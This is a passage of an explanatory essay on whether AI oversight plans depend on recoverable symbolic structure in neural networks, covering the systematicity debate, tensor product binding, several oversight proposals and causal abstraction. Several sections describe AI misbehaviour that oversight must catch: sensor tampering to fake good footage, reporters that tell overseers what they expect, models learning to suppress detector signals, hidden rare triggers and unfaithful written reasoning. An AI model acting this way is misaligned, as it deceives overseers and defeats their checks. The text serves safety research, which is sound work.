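# Can AI alignment rely on recoverable symbolic structure in neural networks?

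## The systematicity debate and what it means for a network to contain symbols

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the program gives good outputs, and nobody decides in advance what any one number should mean. Some proposals for keeping advanced AI under human control nevertheless rest on the assumption that a trained network contains symbols, which are discrete elements, such as a goal, a belief or a plan, that people can find, read and if necessary change. The questions to settle are which proposals for overseeing AI need symbols inside the network and whether the symbols are there.

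Individual symbols matter less than symbolic structure, which means discrete elements combined by rules so that the parts and their arrangement determine the whole. In written arithmetic, for example, 7 − 4 and 4 − 7 use the same three marks, and anyone who knows the marks and the rule can work out both. Logic and computer code also have symbolic structure. The inside of a neural network looks very different, since it consists of long lists of decimal numbers, but people were debating whether networks could still contain symbolic structure decades before today's chatbots.

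### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In the 1980s, cognitive scientists known as connectionists proposed that the mind is a network of simple connected units that operates without symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) replied with an argument that researchers still cite when a network performs impressively on language tasks.

The systematicity debate starts from the observation that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". More generally, whoever can think that a stands in relation R to b (aRb) can also think bRa. This property is called systematicity. Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book would lack it, because a person can memorise any page without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals have it too. They were ready to bet that no creature is "aRb sighted but bRa blind",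 for example able to learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but unable to learn the reverse.

Suppose a mind builds the thought aRb by combining representations of a, R and b according to a rule. It then has everything it needs to build bRa. Now suppose instead that the mind is a network with one node that becomes active for aRb and another for bRa. The labels help the person reading the diagram, but the nodes have no internal parts, so they have none in common. The network could have both nodes or only one, and nothing in its design favours either outcome. A connectionist could stipulate that every network with an aRb node also has a bRa node. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this only restates the fact to be explained, because it gives no mechanism that would enforce the stipulation.

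They accepted that a network could behave systematically. A network can implement a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a symbol-processing computer, and can then do whatever symbols can do. But they denied that a network could explain systematic thought without symbols, and they left connectionists the lesser job of describing the hardware that symbols run on. They also conceded that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) recounts that some critics argued people are less systematic than the argument assumes, while others argued specialised networks can be more systematic than it assumes.

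The systematicity argument concerns explanation as well as behaviour, because a machine can behave systematically without its design explaining why. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest machine for this language is a lookup table with four rows. It handles every sentence, so by any test of behaviour it is perfectly systematic, but nothing in the table explains why it has four rows and not three. If the row for bRa is deleted, the others still work. Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, describes a mind that stores four thoughts as the four suits of a pack of cards. If it loses the heart, which means "John loves Mary", it still has the club, which means "Mary loves John". A mind that builds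 its thoughts from parts can't lose just one of these. To lose "John loves Mary", it must lose John, Mary, loves, or the way of joining them, and then it also loses "Mary loves John".

With a hundred names and one relation, however, a table needs 10,000 rows, while a system that builds its sentences needs only 101 parts and a rule. So when a system handles sentences that were not in its training data, a plain table becomes a poor explanation, and good behaviour counts as evidence, though not proof, about the system's internal structure. The difference also matters to an overseer, for a reason that had little to do with the 1988 dispute. To change how the system treats John, the overseer must find 199 separate rows in a table, but only one part in a system that builds its sentences.

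### Symbols do not guarantee systematicity

In *Explaining Systematicity*, Aizawa (1997) argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn had set a standard of explanation so high that their own theory also fails it. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the objection with a machine that has six words: John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but forbids the reverse of each. Although the machine builds each sentence from parts, and the parts and their order determine what the sentence means, it can represent John's loving Mary but not Mary's loving John.

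To rule out such machines, a defender of symbols has to add that the grammar treats all names alike, which looks much like the connectionist's stipulation about paired nodes. Aizawa compares such additions to one in Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre and needed a special assumption to keep Mercury and Venus close to the Sun in the sky. Copernicus's system doesn't need that assumption, because the positions of their orbits keep them close. By that standard, both theories of mind are like Ptolemy's, since each needs an extra assumption to account for systematicity.

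Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that symbol systems are systematic *by default*, because a grammar that blocks some rearrangements has to sort its names into classes, which makes it strictly more complex than a grammar that allows them all. This seems fair as a comparison between two theories of the human mind. It gives less assurance about a trained network, because training favors whatever fits the data, and the grammar that blocks rearrangements may fit the data well. A network trained on text in which doctors treat patients but patients never treat doctors could learn symbols for both and never learn to combine them the other way round. Finding symbols in a network therefore doesn't settle what it will do with a new combination of them.

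### Activations, layers, heads and directions

The connectionists of the 1980s simulated their networks on computers and trained them. Today's networks are much larger, but the basic idea is the same. A network consists of units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a number, called its activation, that depends on the sum. Activations change with the input, whereas weights are fixed once training ends. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input.

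Most large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it keeps a separate list of activations for each token, often thousands of numbers long. Components called attention heads carry information between tokens. For each token, a head scores the tokens it can access and brings in information mostly from those with high scores. Some heads specialise in finding an earlier stretch of text that resembles the current one and copying what came next.

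A list of numbers is also a point in space. Two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, three give a point in a room, and four thousand give a point in a larger space that obeys the same geometry. A *direction* in that space assigns a fixed weight to each number. How far an activation reaches along a direction is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its weight. For example, the activation (3, 1) measured along the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. A *subspace* is the set of all points that several directions can reach together. In a room, "left–right" and "near–far" together reach every point on a flat surface, like a tabletop. These ideas matter because a variable, meaning a slot that can hold different values and that later steps read, may lie along a direction to which every unit contributes a little, rather than in a single unit. Inspecting units one at a time would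 then never find it.

### The binding problem and tensor products

Much research on the insides of neural networks assumes that each concept has its own vector (a list of numbers) and that the activations for a sentence are roughly the sum of the vectors for its concepts. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same total. To distinguish the two sentences, a representation must also tie each animal to its place in the sentence. Cognitive scientists call that place a *role*, such as subject, and the element that occupies it a *filler*, such as cats. Tying a filler to its role is called *binding*, and the question of how a network does this is the binding problem.

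Fodor and Pylyshyn had already rejected an obvious fix, which is to give the network one feature for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object. If the two features have nothing in common, a system could have one without the other, as with the lookup table. Such features also can't distinguish some thoughts with two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" both produce John-as-agent, Bill-as-agent, Mary-as-patient and Sally-as-patient, along with loving and hating. Finer features, such as agent-of-loving-Mary, would separate the two, but the network would then need roughly one feature for every sentence in the language.

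*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) began as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn and has lasted better than the other replies. It represents every filler and every role as a vector. It binds a filler to its role by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which produces a grid of numbers called the tensor product. The sum of these grids is a tensor product representation of the whole structure.

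For example, let cats be (1, 2) and dogs (3, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). The table omits the verb because it is the same in both sentences.

| | cats chase dogs | dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition of the animals | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Subject bound to its role | rows (1, 0) and (2, 0) | rows (3, 0) and (1, 0) |
| Object bound to its role | rows (0, 3) and (0, 1) | rows (0, 1) and (0, 2) |
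| Sum of the two grids | rows (1, 3) and (2, 1) | rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) |

Tensor products distinguish the sentences, which plain addition can't do. The fillers can also be recovered from the grid, which is called *unbinding*. Multiplying each row of the grid for "cats chase dogs" by the subject vector, entry by entry, and adding the results gives 1 for the first row and 2 for the second, and (1, 2) is cats. Doing the same with the object vector gives (3, 1), which is dogs. Dogs-as-subject and dogs-as-object both come from the same (3, 1), which answers the complaint about unrelated features. A system that has the fillers, the roles and the multiplication can also represent the rearranged sentence. For longer sentences, a filler can be a structure with its own roles.

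Unbinding is exact only while the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a mixture of the others, and a two-dimensional space holds at most two such vectors. If we add the verb, with (1, 1) as its role vector and (2, 2) as the vector for chase, unbinding with the same subject vector as before gives (3, 4), which is cats mixed with chase. The structure remains, but it is now approximate. Smolensky considered it a virtue that an overfull representation degrades gradually rather than all at once.

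He showed that vectors *can* carry symbolic structure. This leaves open whether ordinary training leads a network to adopt such structure. In 1990 he doubted that the learning methods of the day were strong enough for a network to work out representations of language unaided.

### Three positions

If a network turns out to contain something like these grids, does it have symbols? Fodor and Pylyshyn's followers pose a dilemma, which the abstract of *Systematicity redux* states: a network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to symbols. The proposed answers go by three names.

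*Eliminativism* holds that symbols are dispensable. They may be useful for roughly describing what a network does, but the accurate explanation is in terms of units and weights, and the symbolic description will sometimes mislead. *Implementationalism*, the view of Fodor and Pylyshyn, holds that a network can match a symbol system only by implementing one. *Limitivism*, an intermediate view that goes back to Smolensky, holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but realise them only approximately in practice. McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism because, in experiments, editing the supposed symbols inside language models usually, but not always, changed the output as predicted. They leave open whether the limit involves more training, larger networks, finer numerical precision or something else.

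Smolensky wouldn't have wanted the match to be exact. He wrote that a network that only implemented a symbolic program might be faster and might survive damage to its hardware, but would be just as brittle as the program. Someone who wants to oversee a network would prefer an exact match, because if implementationalism is true, a correct reading of the symbols is a correct reading of the system. If eliminativism is true, such a reading is a paraphrase, and nobody can say in advance where it will fail. If limitivism is true, the reading is right most of the time, and its value to an overseer depends on what happens in the remaining cases.

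Griffiths and colleagues argue that symbols may belong only to the computational level of explanation, one of three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished for systems that process information. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and what a good solution looks like. The algorithmic level describes the steps and representations the system uses, and the implementation level describes its physical parts. Combining familiar elements in new ways, producing novel sentences and learning from few examples all used to count as signs of symbols in the human mind, and networks now do these things too. But the networks learned from language, code and mathematics, which symbolic systems generated. A network that approximates such a system well will look symbolic from outside, whatever steps it uses.

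The equation for a ball's path predicts where a fielder running to catch it will end up, but the fielder may only be running so as to keep the ball steady in view, without using the equation at all. If networks are like this, a symbolic description could predict their outputs rather well even though they contain no variables that could be read or changed. Griffiths and colleagues argue that the old behavioural evidence no longer decides the matter, and that a case for symbols at the algorithmic level needs either new kinds of evidence or a better account of how networks produce the behaviour. They don't claim to have shown that networks lack such symbols. One of them, R. Thomas McCoy, is also the first author of the 2026 paper, which takes up that challenge and concludes that symbols do figure in the internal processing.

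### Present, used, recoverable

Disputes about symbols in networks often conflate three questions that can have different answers. One is whether the structure is *present*, meaning that the activations match a set of roles and fillers, or of variables and values, too closely for the match to be an accident.

Another question is whether the network uses the structure it contains. The grid for "cats chase dogs" might sit in a middle layer while the later layers get their answer from somewhere else. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, describe a related case in which one component of a model has systematic representations, but an unsystematic component sits between it and the output. Such a model fails behavioural tests even though it contains the structure. The only way to find out whether a network uses the structure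 is to change it and see what the network does.

The remaining question is whether people can *recover* it, meaning locate, read and change it with a method that works on new inputs. In the table above, anyone can see that the left-hand column holds the subject. If the role vectors had been (1, 1) and (1, −1), the grid for "cats chase dogs" would have had the rows (4, −2) and (3, 1), and every number would have depended on both animals. Someone who knew the role vectors could still recover all the information with a little arithmetic, but a trained network doesn't come with a list of its role vectors.

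## What different oversight plans require of a network's insides

How much of a network's structure people need to recover depends on what they want to do with it. Replacing the network with a program that can be proved to behave as intended requires the whole algorithm, while warning of trouble requires only a number that rises when trouble is near. Other plans fall in between because they depend on finding a few particular variables, such as the goal a system is pursuing. The plans also differ in how much damage a small error does, and those that need the most structure aren't always the most sensitive to error.

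### Extracting the whole program

Neural networks are much better than hand-written software at learning. Training can improve a network in many tiny steps because a small change to a weight makes a small change to the output, whereas a small change to a Python program usually breaks it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that this advantage ends when training does, because ordinary software could then run the same algorithm about as efficiently. They would therefore use a network to discover the algorithm, then rewrite the algorithm as ordinary code and prove that the code meets a formal specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the code must and must not do. Secure hardware would run a powerful program only if it came with such a proof.

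They see two ways to get the code. A language model might write it directly, as a physicist can write down the law of falling bodies without knowing how her own brain tracks a ball. They worry that this may require an AI as capable as a person, and that the plan could be too late by then. Alternatively, a second AI with access to every weight and activation could work out what the first one learned. This would be an ambitious form of *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of networks through their internal mechanisms. As a practice problem, they suggest training a network on unsorted lists paired with their sorted versions, then trying to recover a sorting algorithm from the network alone.

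Short programs for sorting exist, but it is much less clear that a program of manageable size exists for everything a language model does. Tegmark and Omohundro call the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy verification, so they expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks.

The plan requires more structure than any other, but it tolerates extraction mistakes surprisingly well because the proof covers the code that runs. If the extraction misses part of what the network learned, the code will be less capable but will still meet its specification. If a developer instead keeps the network running and treats the extracted code as a description of it, the proof doesn't cover the running system, and the network may act dangerously on a rare input where it differs from the code. Both approaches fail if the specification is bad, since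 the proof shows only that the code meets the specification.

### Checking outputs and leaving the network alone

Checking a proof is easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker that is only 300 lines of Python. Oversight could therefore work without extracting anything from the network. An AI that nobody understands would propose an action along with a proof that the action is safe, and a small trusted program would accept or reject the proof.

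*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of plans with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't. In one example, a language model translates software from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do what the old one did and to have none of a list of security flaws. The world model covers the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. If the verifier approves the translation, it doesn't matter how the language model produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues state that the guarantee holds even if the AI system remains uninterpretable.

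The world model is a separate object that engineers can design to be readable, and ideally people should be able to read it. It also has to be accurate, because its errors accumulate. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

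A plan that seems to avoid interpreting the network's insides can still require it through the specification. Suppose the requirement is that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on so many facts about the person and the world that the world model would have to be enormously detailed. It might be easier to require that the chatbot never gives advice it *believes* to be harmful. But then, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, the verifier needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from the system.

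### Finding one goal and rewriting it

The plan in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search* (Wentworth, 2022) requires recovering much less than a whole program from the network. Wentworth argued that anyone with great interpretability tools could simply set an AI system's goal directly. This was a reply to alignment researchers who kept proposing elaborate training schemes and adding that the schemes would work better with such tools.

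A *search* here is a process that takes a goal and looks for a plan to achieve it, as a route planner does with a destination. It is *retargetable* if someone can swap the goal without changing anything else. Wentworth assumes that a powerful AI will develop such a search, following an earlier argument that training can produce networks that are themselves optimisers. He also assumes that the AI will have an internal concept of something people would like it to aim for, such as human values, the user's intentions, or corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction). The second assumption rests on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that very different minds in the same world end up with much the same concepts.

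Given both assumptions, the procedure has three steps:

1. Find the AI's concept of the chosen target.
2. Find the search.
3. Rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal.

If this worked, it would remove the *inner alignment* problem, which is that a system may pursue a goal other than the one its developers trained it for. Wentworth acknowledges that it would not settle which target to choose. He also expects that the AI won't have a ready-made concept for the right target, so people would have to express the target using the concepts it does have. They would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was still only partly formed, or the AI might become misaligned before they corrected it. He doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He argues that if his assumptions fail,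 many rival schemes face serious problems too, and that an AI without a general search may not be so dangerous.

### Is there a search to retarget?

In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that the systems people care about will contain a retargetable search. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of the work is coming up with those plans, so changing the rule for choosing among them may have little effect.

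Wentworth replied that a search doesn't have to try every option. Someone planning a route through a maze can start by ignoring the walls. The straight-line distance to the exit then roughly indicates which turns are promising, and the same method works for any other destination. Such shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal, so they would still work if the goal changed.

But many shortcuts do depend on the goal. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised rules for judging whether a move is likely to win. Someone who wanted it to collect as many pawns as possible could easily give the search a new goal, but the rules about winning and the tables of solved endgames would be useless. Replacing them would probably take a new learning process. Xu thought such shortcuts could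 matter enormously, and compared sorting a list at random with using a sorting algorithm. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so shuffling them until they are sorted takes millions of attempts on average, while a good algorithm needs a few dozen comparisons. Another participant answered that an AI general enough to be worrying must already cope with many different tasks, and that pursuing human values inefficiently might be good enough. Xu worried that a retargeted system might have to compete with more efficient ones.

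The exchange between Shah and Wentworth narrowed their disagreement. Shah pointed out that if a system is one big search that only ever serves one goal, training strongly favors building that goal into the shortcuts, which leaves no separate place where the goal could be overwritten. Wentworth was instead imagining a system that calls its search repeatedly with new subgoals. He would overwrite only the "outermost call", meaning the goal that all the subgoals serve. Shah accepted that a trained system could look like this and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but he still expected real systems to rely mostly on know-how tuned to their training.

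They also disagreed about whether people could be retargeted. Wentworth thought that someone with full access to a human brain could probably do it, since people routinely take on arbitrary tasks at work, though the result would be very unlike a normal human. Shah expected the opposite. The work example gives Wentworth's view only limited support, because people take on a task for reasons of their own and drop it when those reasons lapse. It shows that people have a slot for their current task, not that they have the slot for ultimate goals that the plan requires.

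Even if a network has a clean slot for a goal, the concept placed there may be too imprecise to serve as one. A network learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. A chatbot may have a single concept that covers both what users ask for and what they would want on reflection, because nothing in its training distinguished the two. A powerful search aimed at that concept could well produce outcomes where they differ. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same danger for safety specifications, where a proxy that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy.

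Shah's other reason for preferring more complicated schemes was that they remain partly useful when the tools are poor. In *debate*, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. If the tools can show only that certain units are active, one debater could still use this to argue that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use such limited evidence. Wentworth agreed that this was a crux, along with the doubt about search.

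Retargeting remains a small research area. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an undated entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that one to ten people work full-time on the wider agenda that includes retargeting.

### Logging beliefs and goals

An overseer who only wants to read the network, not rewrite it, still needs more than a list of concepts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) imagines a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. The system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", so the overseer needs to know how the concepts are combined (the binding problem). The overseer also needs to know the system's attitude towards the proposition. A system that represents a war may be recording that one has begun, estimating how likely one is, or aiming to start one. Philosophers call states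 such as believing, wanting and supposing *propositional attitudes*.

Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, in which a program takes the computational facts about an AI and lists its propositional attitudes over time. For a chess player, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the new goal of making that move, and the move itself. No program could list every attitude, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The program would have to list only attitudes that are active at the time or that match a query.

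Chalmers finds that current methods each supply only part of this:

- *Probes*, which are small classifiers that people train to read a property from activations, usually handle one proposition at a time, and training them requires knowing when the proposition is true.
- *Sparse autoencoders* rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. One that Anthropic trained on its Claude 3 Sonnet model had 34 million entries, of which around 100 were active at a time. The entries can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but they mostly correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and not to whole propositions.
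- The reasoning that many models write out before answering does come in full sentences, but it often leaves out or misstates what actually led to the answer.

Thought logging doesn't require Fodor and Pylyshyn to be right. Chalmers argues that a system can have propositional attitudes without a language of thought. He is willing to apply a thin version of the idea to a thermostat, which on this view represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. A goal in this thin sense might be spread across a whole network. An overseer could then read the goal in an accurate log but would have no single part of the network to rewrite.

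A partial log would still be useful, so this plan tolerates more error than retargeting does. But some errors are much worse than others. Dropping a "not" reverses the meaning of an entry, and someone reading the log can't tell a goal that the method missed from one that the network doesn't have.

### Knowledge that people can't check

People can easily test a log of a chess program's beliefs about the board by looking at the board. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an ARC report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a case where people can't look. They imagine an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a sequence of actions, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage shows happy people whatever is happening. The predictor may well represent the tampering, since it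 affects the footage, and the problem is how to get that information out of the predictor.

An obvious approach is to train a second network, a *reporter*, to answer questions using the predictor's activations. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes two reporters this training could produce, using the example of a diamond on a pedestal. A *direct translator* reports whether the predictor represents the diamond as being there. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the footage would think. Both answer yes when the diamond is safe and the footage shows it. If a thief has taken the diamond and faked the footage, the translator answers no, but the simulator still answers yes. People can only supply training answers for cases they understand, and the two reporters agree in those cases, so a reporter's score doesn't show which kind it is.

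ARC ran a prize for solutions and answered many proposals with counterexamples. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same. ARC replied that a reporter could vary its answers without being more truthful, by using the predictor's activations as random numbers to pick among situations that fit the footage.

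This plan needs the relevant fact to be present in the network and a faithful translation of it into human terms. It doesn't strictly need the fact to be stored in a discrete variable, or people to know where it is stored. A recoverable variable for whether the diamond is there would help a great deal, because people could read it directly instead of trusting a reporter. But they would have to distinguish it from a variable for what the footage will show, which has the same value in every case they can check. Errors are also hard to notice, because a bad reporter gives wrong answers precisely in the cases people can't check.

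### Signals that only need to predict

*Is Interpretability All We Need?* (2023) proposes a more modest plan than retargeting. Developers would build detectors for when a language model is simulating a character with an undesirable trait, such as supervillainy. They could ignore an alarm if the user wants a superhero comic, but would discard the text and generate it again if the user is planning a UN disarmament conference. The detectors need excellent recall, meaning that they catch nearly every real case, but their precision can be mediocre, meaning that many of the alarms are false.

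Those two measures can be far apart. Suppose 100 out of every million outputs are harmful, and a detector catches 99 of them while also flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10,100 alarms, of which only about one in a hundred will be genuine. The detector is well worth using if each alarm just means generating the text again, which adds about 1% to the computing required, but it is useless if each alarm means shutting the system down.

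A detector like this needs only a signal that correlates with the unwanted behaviour, not a variable that the network uses, so it hardly matters whether the network contains symbols. But nobody knows when the correlation will fail. It may fail on an unfamiliar kind of input, or after developers train the model to avoid triggering the detector, which may teach the model to suppress the signal without changing the behaviour.

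### Explanations that people needn't read

ARC's current research aims for much stronger assurance than a warning signal provides, without relying on human-readable concepts. It uses *heuristic arguments*, which estimate the result of a calculation without proving it, by treating parts of the calculation as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone samples 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. The usual estimate is 40 divided by 1,000, or 0.04, which assumes that the other numbers resemble the sample. A *mechanistic* estimator instead starts from the presumption that +1 and −1 are equally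 common and that one number's score can't be used to predict another's. Its initial estimate is therefore zero, and the sampled scores add only their contribution to the full average. The result is 40 divided by about a billion, which is much closer to the truth.

The same caution would be valuable with an AI that behaves well in every test but does something terrible in response to a rare trigger. An estimator that works from the weights, rather than from samples of behaviour, might quantify the risk even if nobody has ever seen the trigger. ARC hopes to record structure as it forms during training, use those records to improve the estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

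ARC does assume there is structure to find. Its *no-coincidence principle* holds that if a network behaves in a way that would be very surprising for random weights, there is a reason. But the reason doesn't have to involve goals, beliefs or anything else people have a word for, and it might take the form of a series of computer programs. Watching the training matters because the algorithm might be impossible to recover afterwards. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible inspection reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a finished network's algorithm were hidden that well, inspecting the network would be hopeless. This possibility is a problem for every plan that starts with a finished network.

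So far ARC has results for much simpler cases. For multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks without attention heads, it has an algorithm that estimates the average output for random inputs more efficiently than sampling does, averaged over random settings of the weights. ARC hopes this generalises. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that mechanistic methods can do at least as well as random sampling wherever sampling works. Trained networks are harder because they are full of structure, and ARC acknowledges in its 2026 post that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and using it. ARC's older aim of detecting when a model produces a good-looking output for the wrong reasons, which Xu discussed in an interview with Filan (2023), is now mostly on hold.

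The plan still needs some human concepts, because someone has to define mathematically which outcomes are good or catastrophic. The 2026 post calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explains why he came back to run the organisation even though he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than a 50% chance that such explanations are practical to find. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

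| Plan | Structure required | Tolerance for error |
|---|---|---|
| Extract a program and run it in place of the network | The whole learned algorithm, as code | Gaps in the extraction cost capability; errors in the specification cost safety |
| Verify outputs against a world model | None in the network, unless the specification mentions its beliefs | Low for the world model and specification, and errors add up over many steps |
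| Retarget the search | A precise concept of the target and a single slot for the overall goal | Very low, since the system pursues a wrong target just as competently |
| Log beliefs and goals | Propositions, each with its attitude | Moderate; partial logs help, but a lost "not" or a missing goal can mislead |
| Elicit latent knowledge | The relevant facts, in any form that a reporter can translate faithfully | Low, because errors fall where people can't check the answers |
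| Warning lights | Any signal that predicts trouble | High for false alarms, low for missed cases |
| Heuristic arguments | An explanation of the network's behaviour, which people needn't be able to read | Small errors in the estimate are acceptable if training can't exploit them |

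## Mathematical results on when a network implements an algorithm

Retargeting a search only makes sense if some part of the network works like a goal variable in a program. Correct outputs can't show this, since a lookup table can produce them too. The most developed test is *causal abstraction*, which compares a network with a simpler algorithm by changing corresponding parts of each and checking whether the effects match.

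### One intervention, worked through

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task that psychologists devised to study abstract thought in children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. If the pairs are (x1, x2) and (x3, x4), the answer is (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4). Chimpanzees can do this task, but pigeons so far haven't.

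The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. *Left* records whether x1 equals x2, and *Right* records whether x3 equals x4. The last step checks whether Left and Right agree. Left and Right are the high-level variables, and the network's activations are the low-level ones. A *mapping* specifies which part of the activations stands for each high-level variable and how to translate that part's values into "true" or "false".

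Geiger and colleagues give a small hand-built network in which the mapping is easy to see. Each object is a 0 or a 1. The first hidden layer has four units, which compute x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3, and output 0 whenever the result is negative. If x1 equals x2, the first two units both output 0; otherwise, one of them outputs 1. So this pair represents Left, and the other pair represents Right in the same way.

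An *interchange intervention* replaces part of the network's activity on one input, the base, with its activity on another, the source. Let the base be A, A, B, B, with A = 1 and B = 0. Both pairs match, the four units are 0, 0, 0, 0, and the network outputs "true". Let the source be A, B, B, B, where the left pair doesn't match and the first two units are 1, 0. The intervention copies those two numbers into the base run, and the later layers then finish the computation. In the algorithm, this makes Left false and leaves Right true, so the output should change to "false". The later layers receive 1, 0, 0, 0 and do output "false".

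The source A, B, A, B gives a stricter test. Neither of its pairs matches, so its correct answer is "true", the same as for the base. Copying Left from it into the base should still produce "false", but a patch that carried over only the source's final answer would produce "true".

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If the score is 100% over all possible interventions, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network, and approximate versions of the definition cover networks that score lower. Scores should be compared with the score of a patch that has no effect. If each pair matches half the time, the swapped-in value of Left differs from the original only half the time, so such a patch already scores 50%.

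### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks are rarely organized as neatly as the hand-built one. When Geiger and others trained a network on this task, they couldn't find separate sets of units for Left and Right, but they did find the two variables after rotating the activation space.

A rotation helps when each unit mixes Left and Right. Suppose true is 1, false is 0, one unit stores Right + Left, and another stores Right − Left. In the base run, on A, A, B, B, the units' values are 2 and 0. On A, B, B, B, they are 1 and 1. Copying only the first unit's value from the second run into the base run gives 1 and 0, which would make Left and Right both one half, because neither unit stores Left by itself. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis measures Left and the other measures Right. Copying along the Left axis gives 1 and 1, the correct values for Left false and Right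 true.

*Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher writes down a candidate algorithm, picks a layer, and decides how many dimensions each variable gets. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a base input and a source input.
2. Run the algorithm with the chosen variable swapped, to get the answer the network ought to give.
3. Rotate the network's activations, swap the coordinates assigned to that variable, rotate back, and let the network finish.
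4. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network's answer moves towards the algorithm's.

The adjustments use gradient descent, the step-by-step method for training networks, but the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures accuracy on interventions that the search didn't use.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the experiment on a network with three layers of 16 units that solved the task over 99% of the time. They used 1.28 million interventions to learn each mapping and 10,000 to test it. With linear mappings, accuracy was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. The definition of causal abstraction does not require mappings to be linear, so this drop alone does not show that the network works out Left and Right early on and has merged them into an answer by the end.

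### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto any network that solves the task. Their theorem needs five assumptions:

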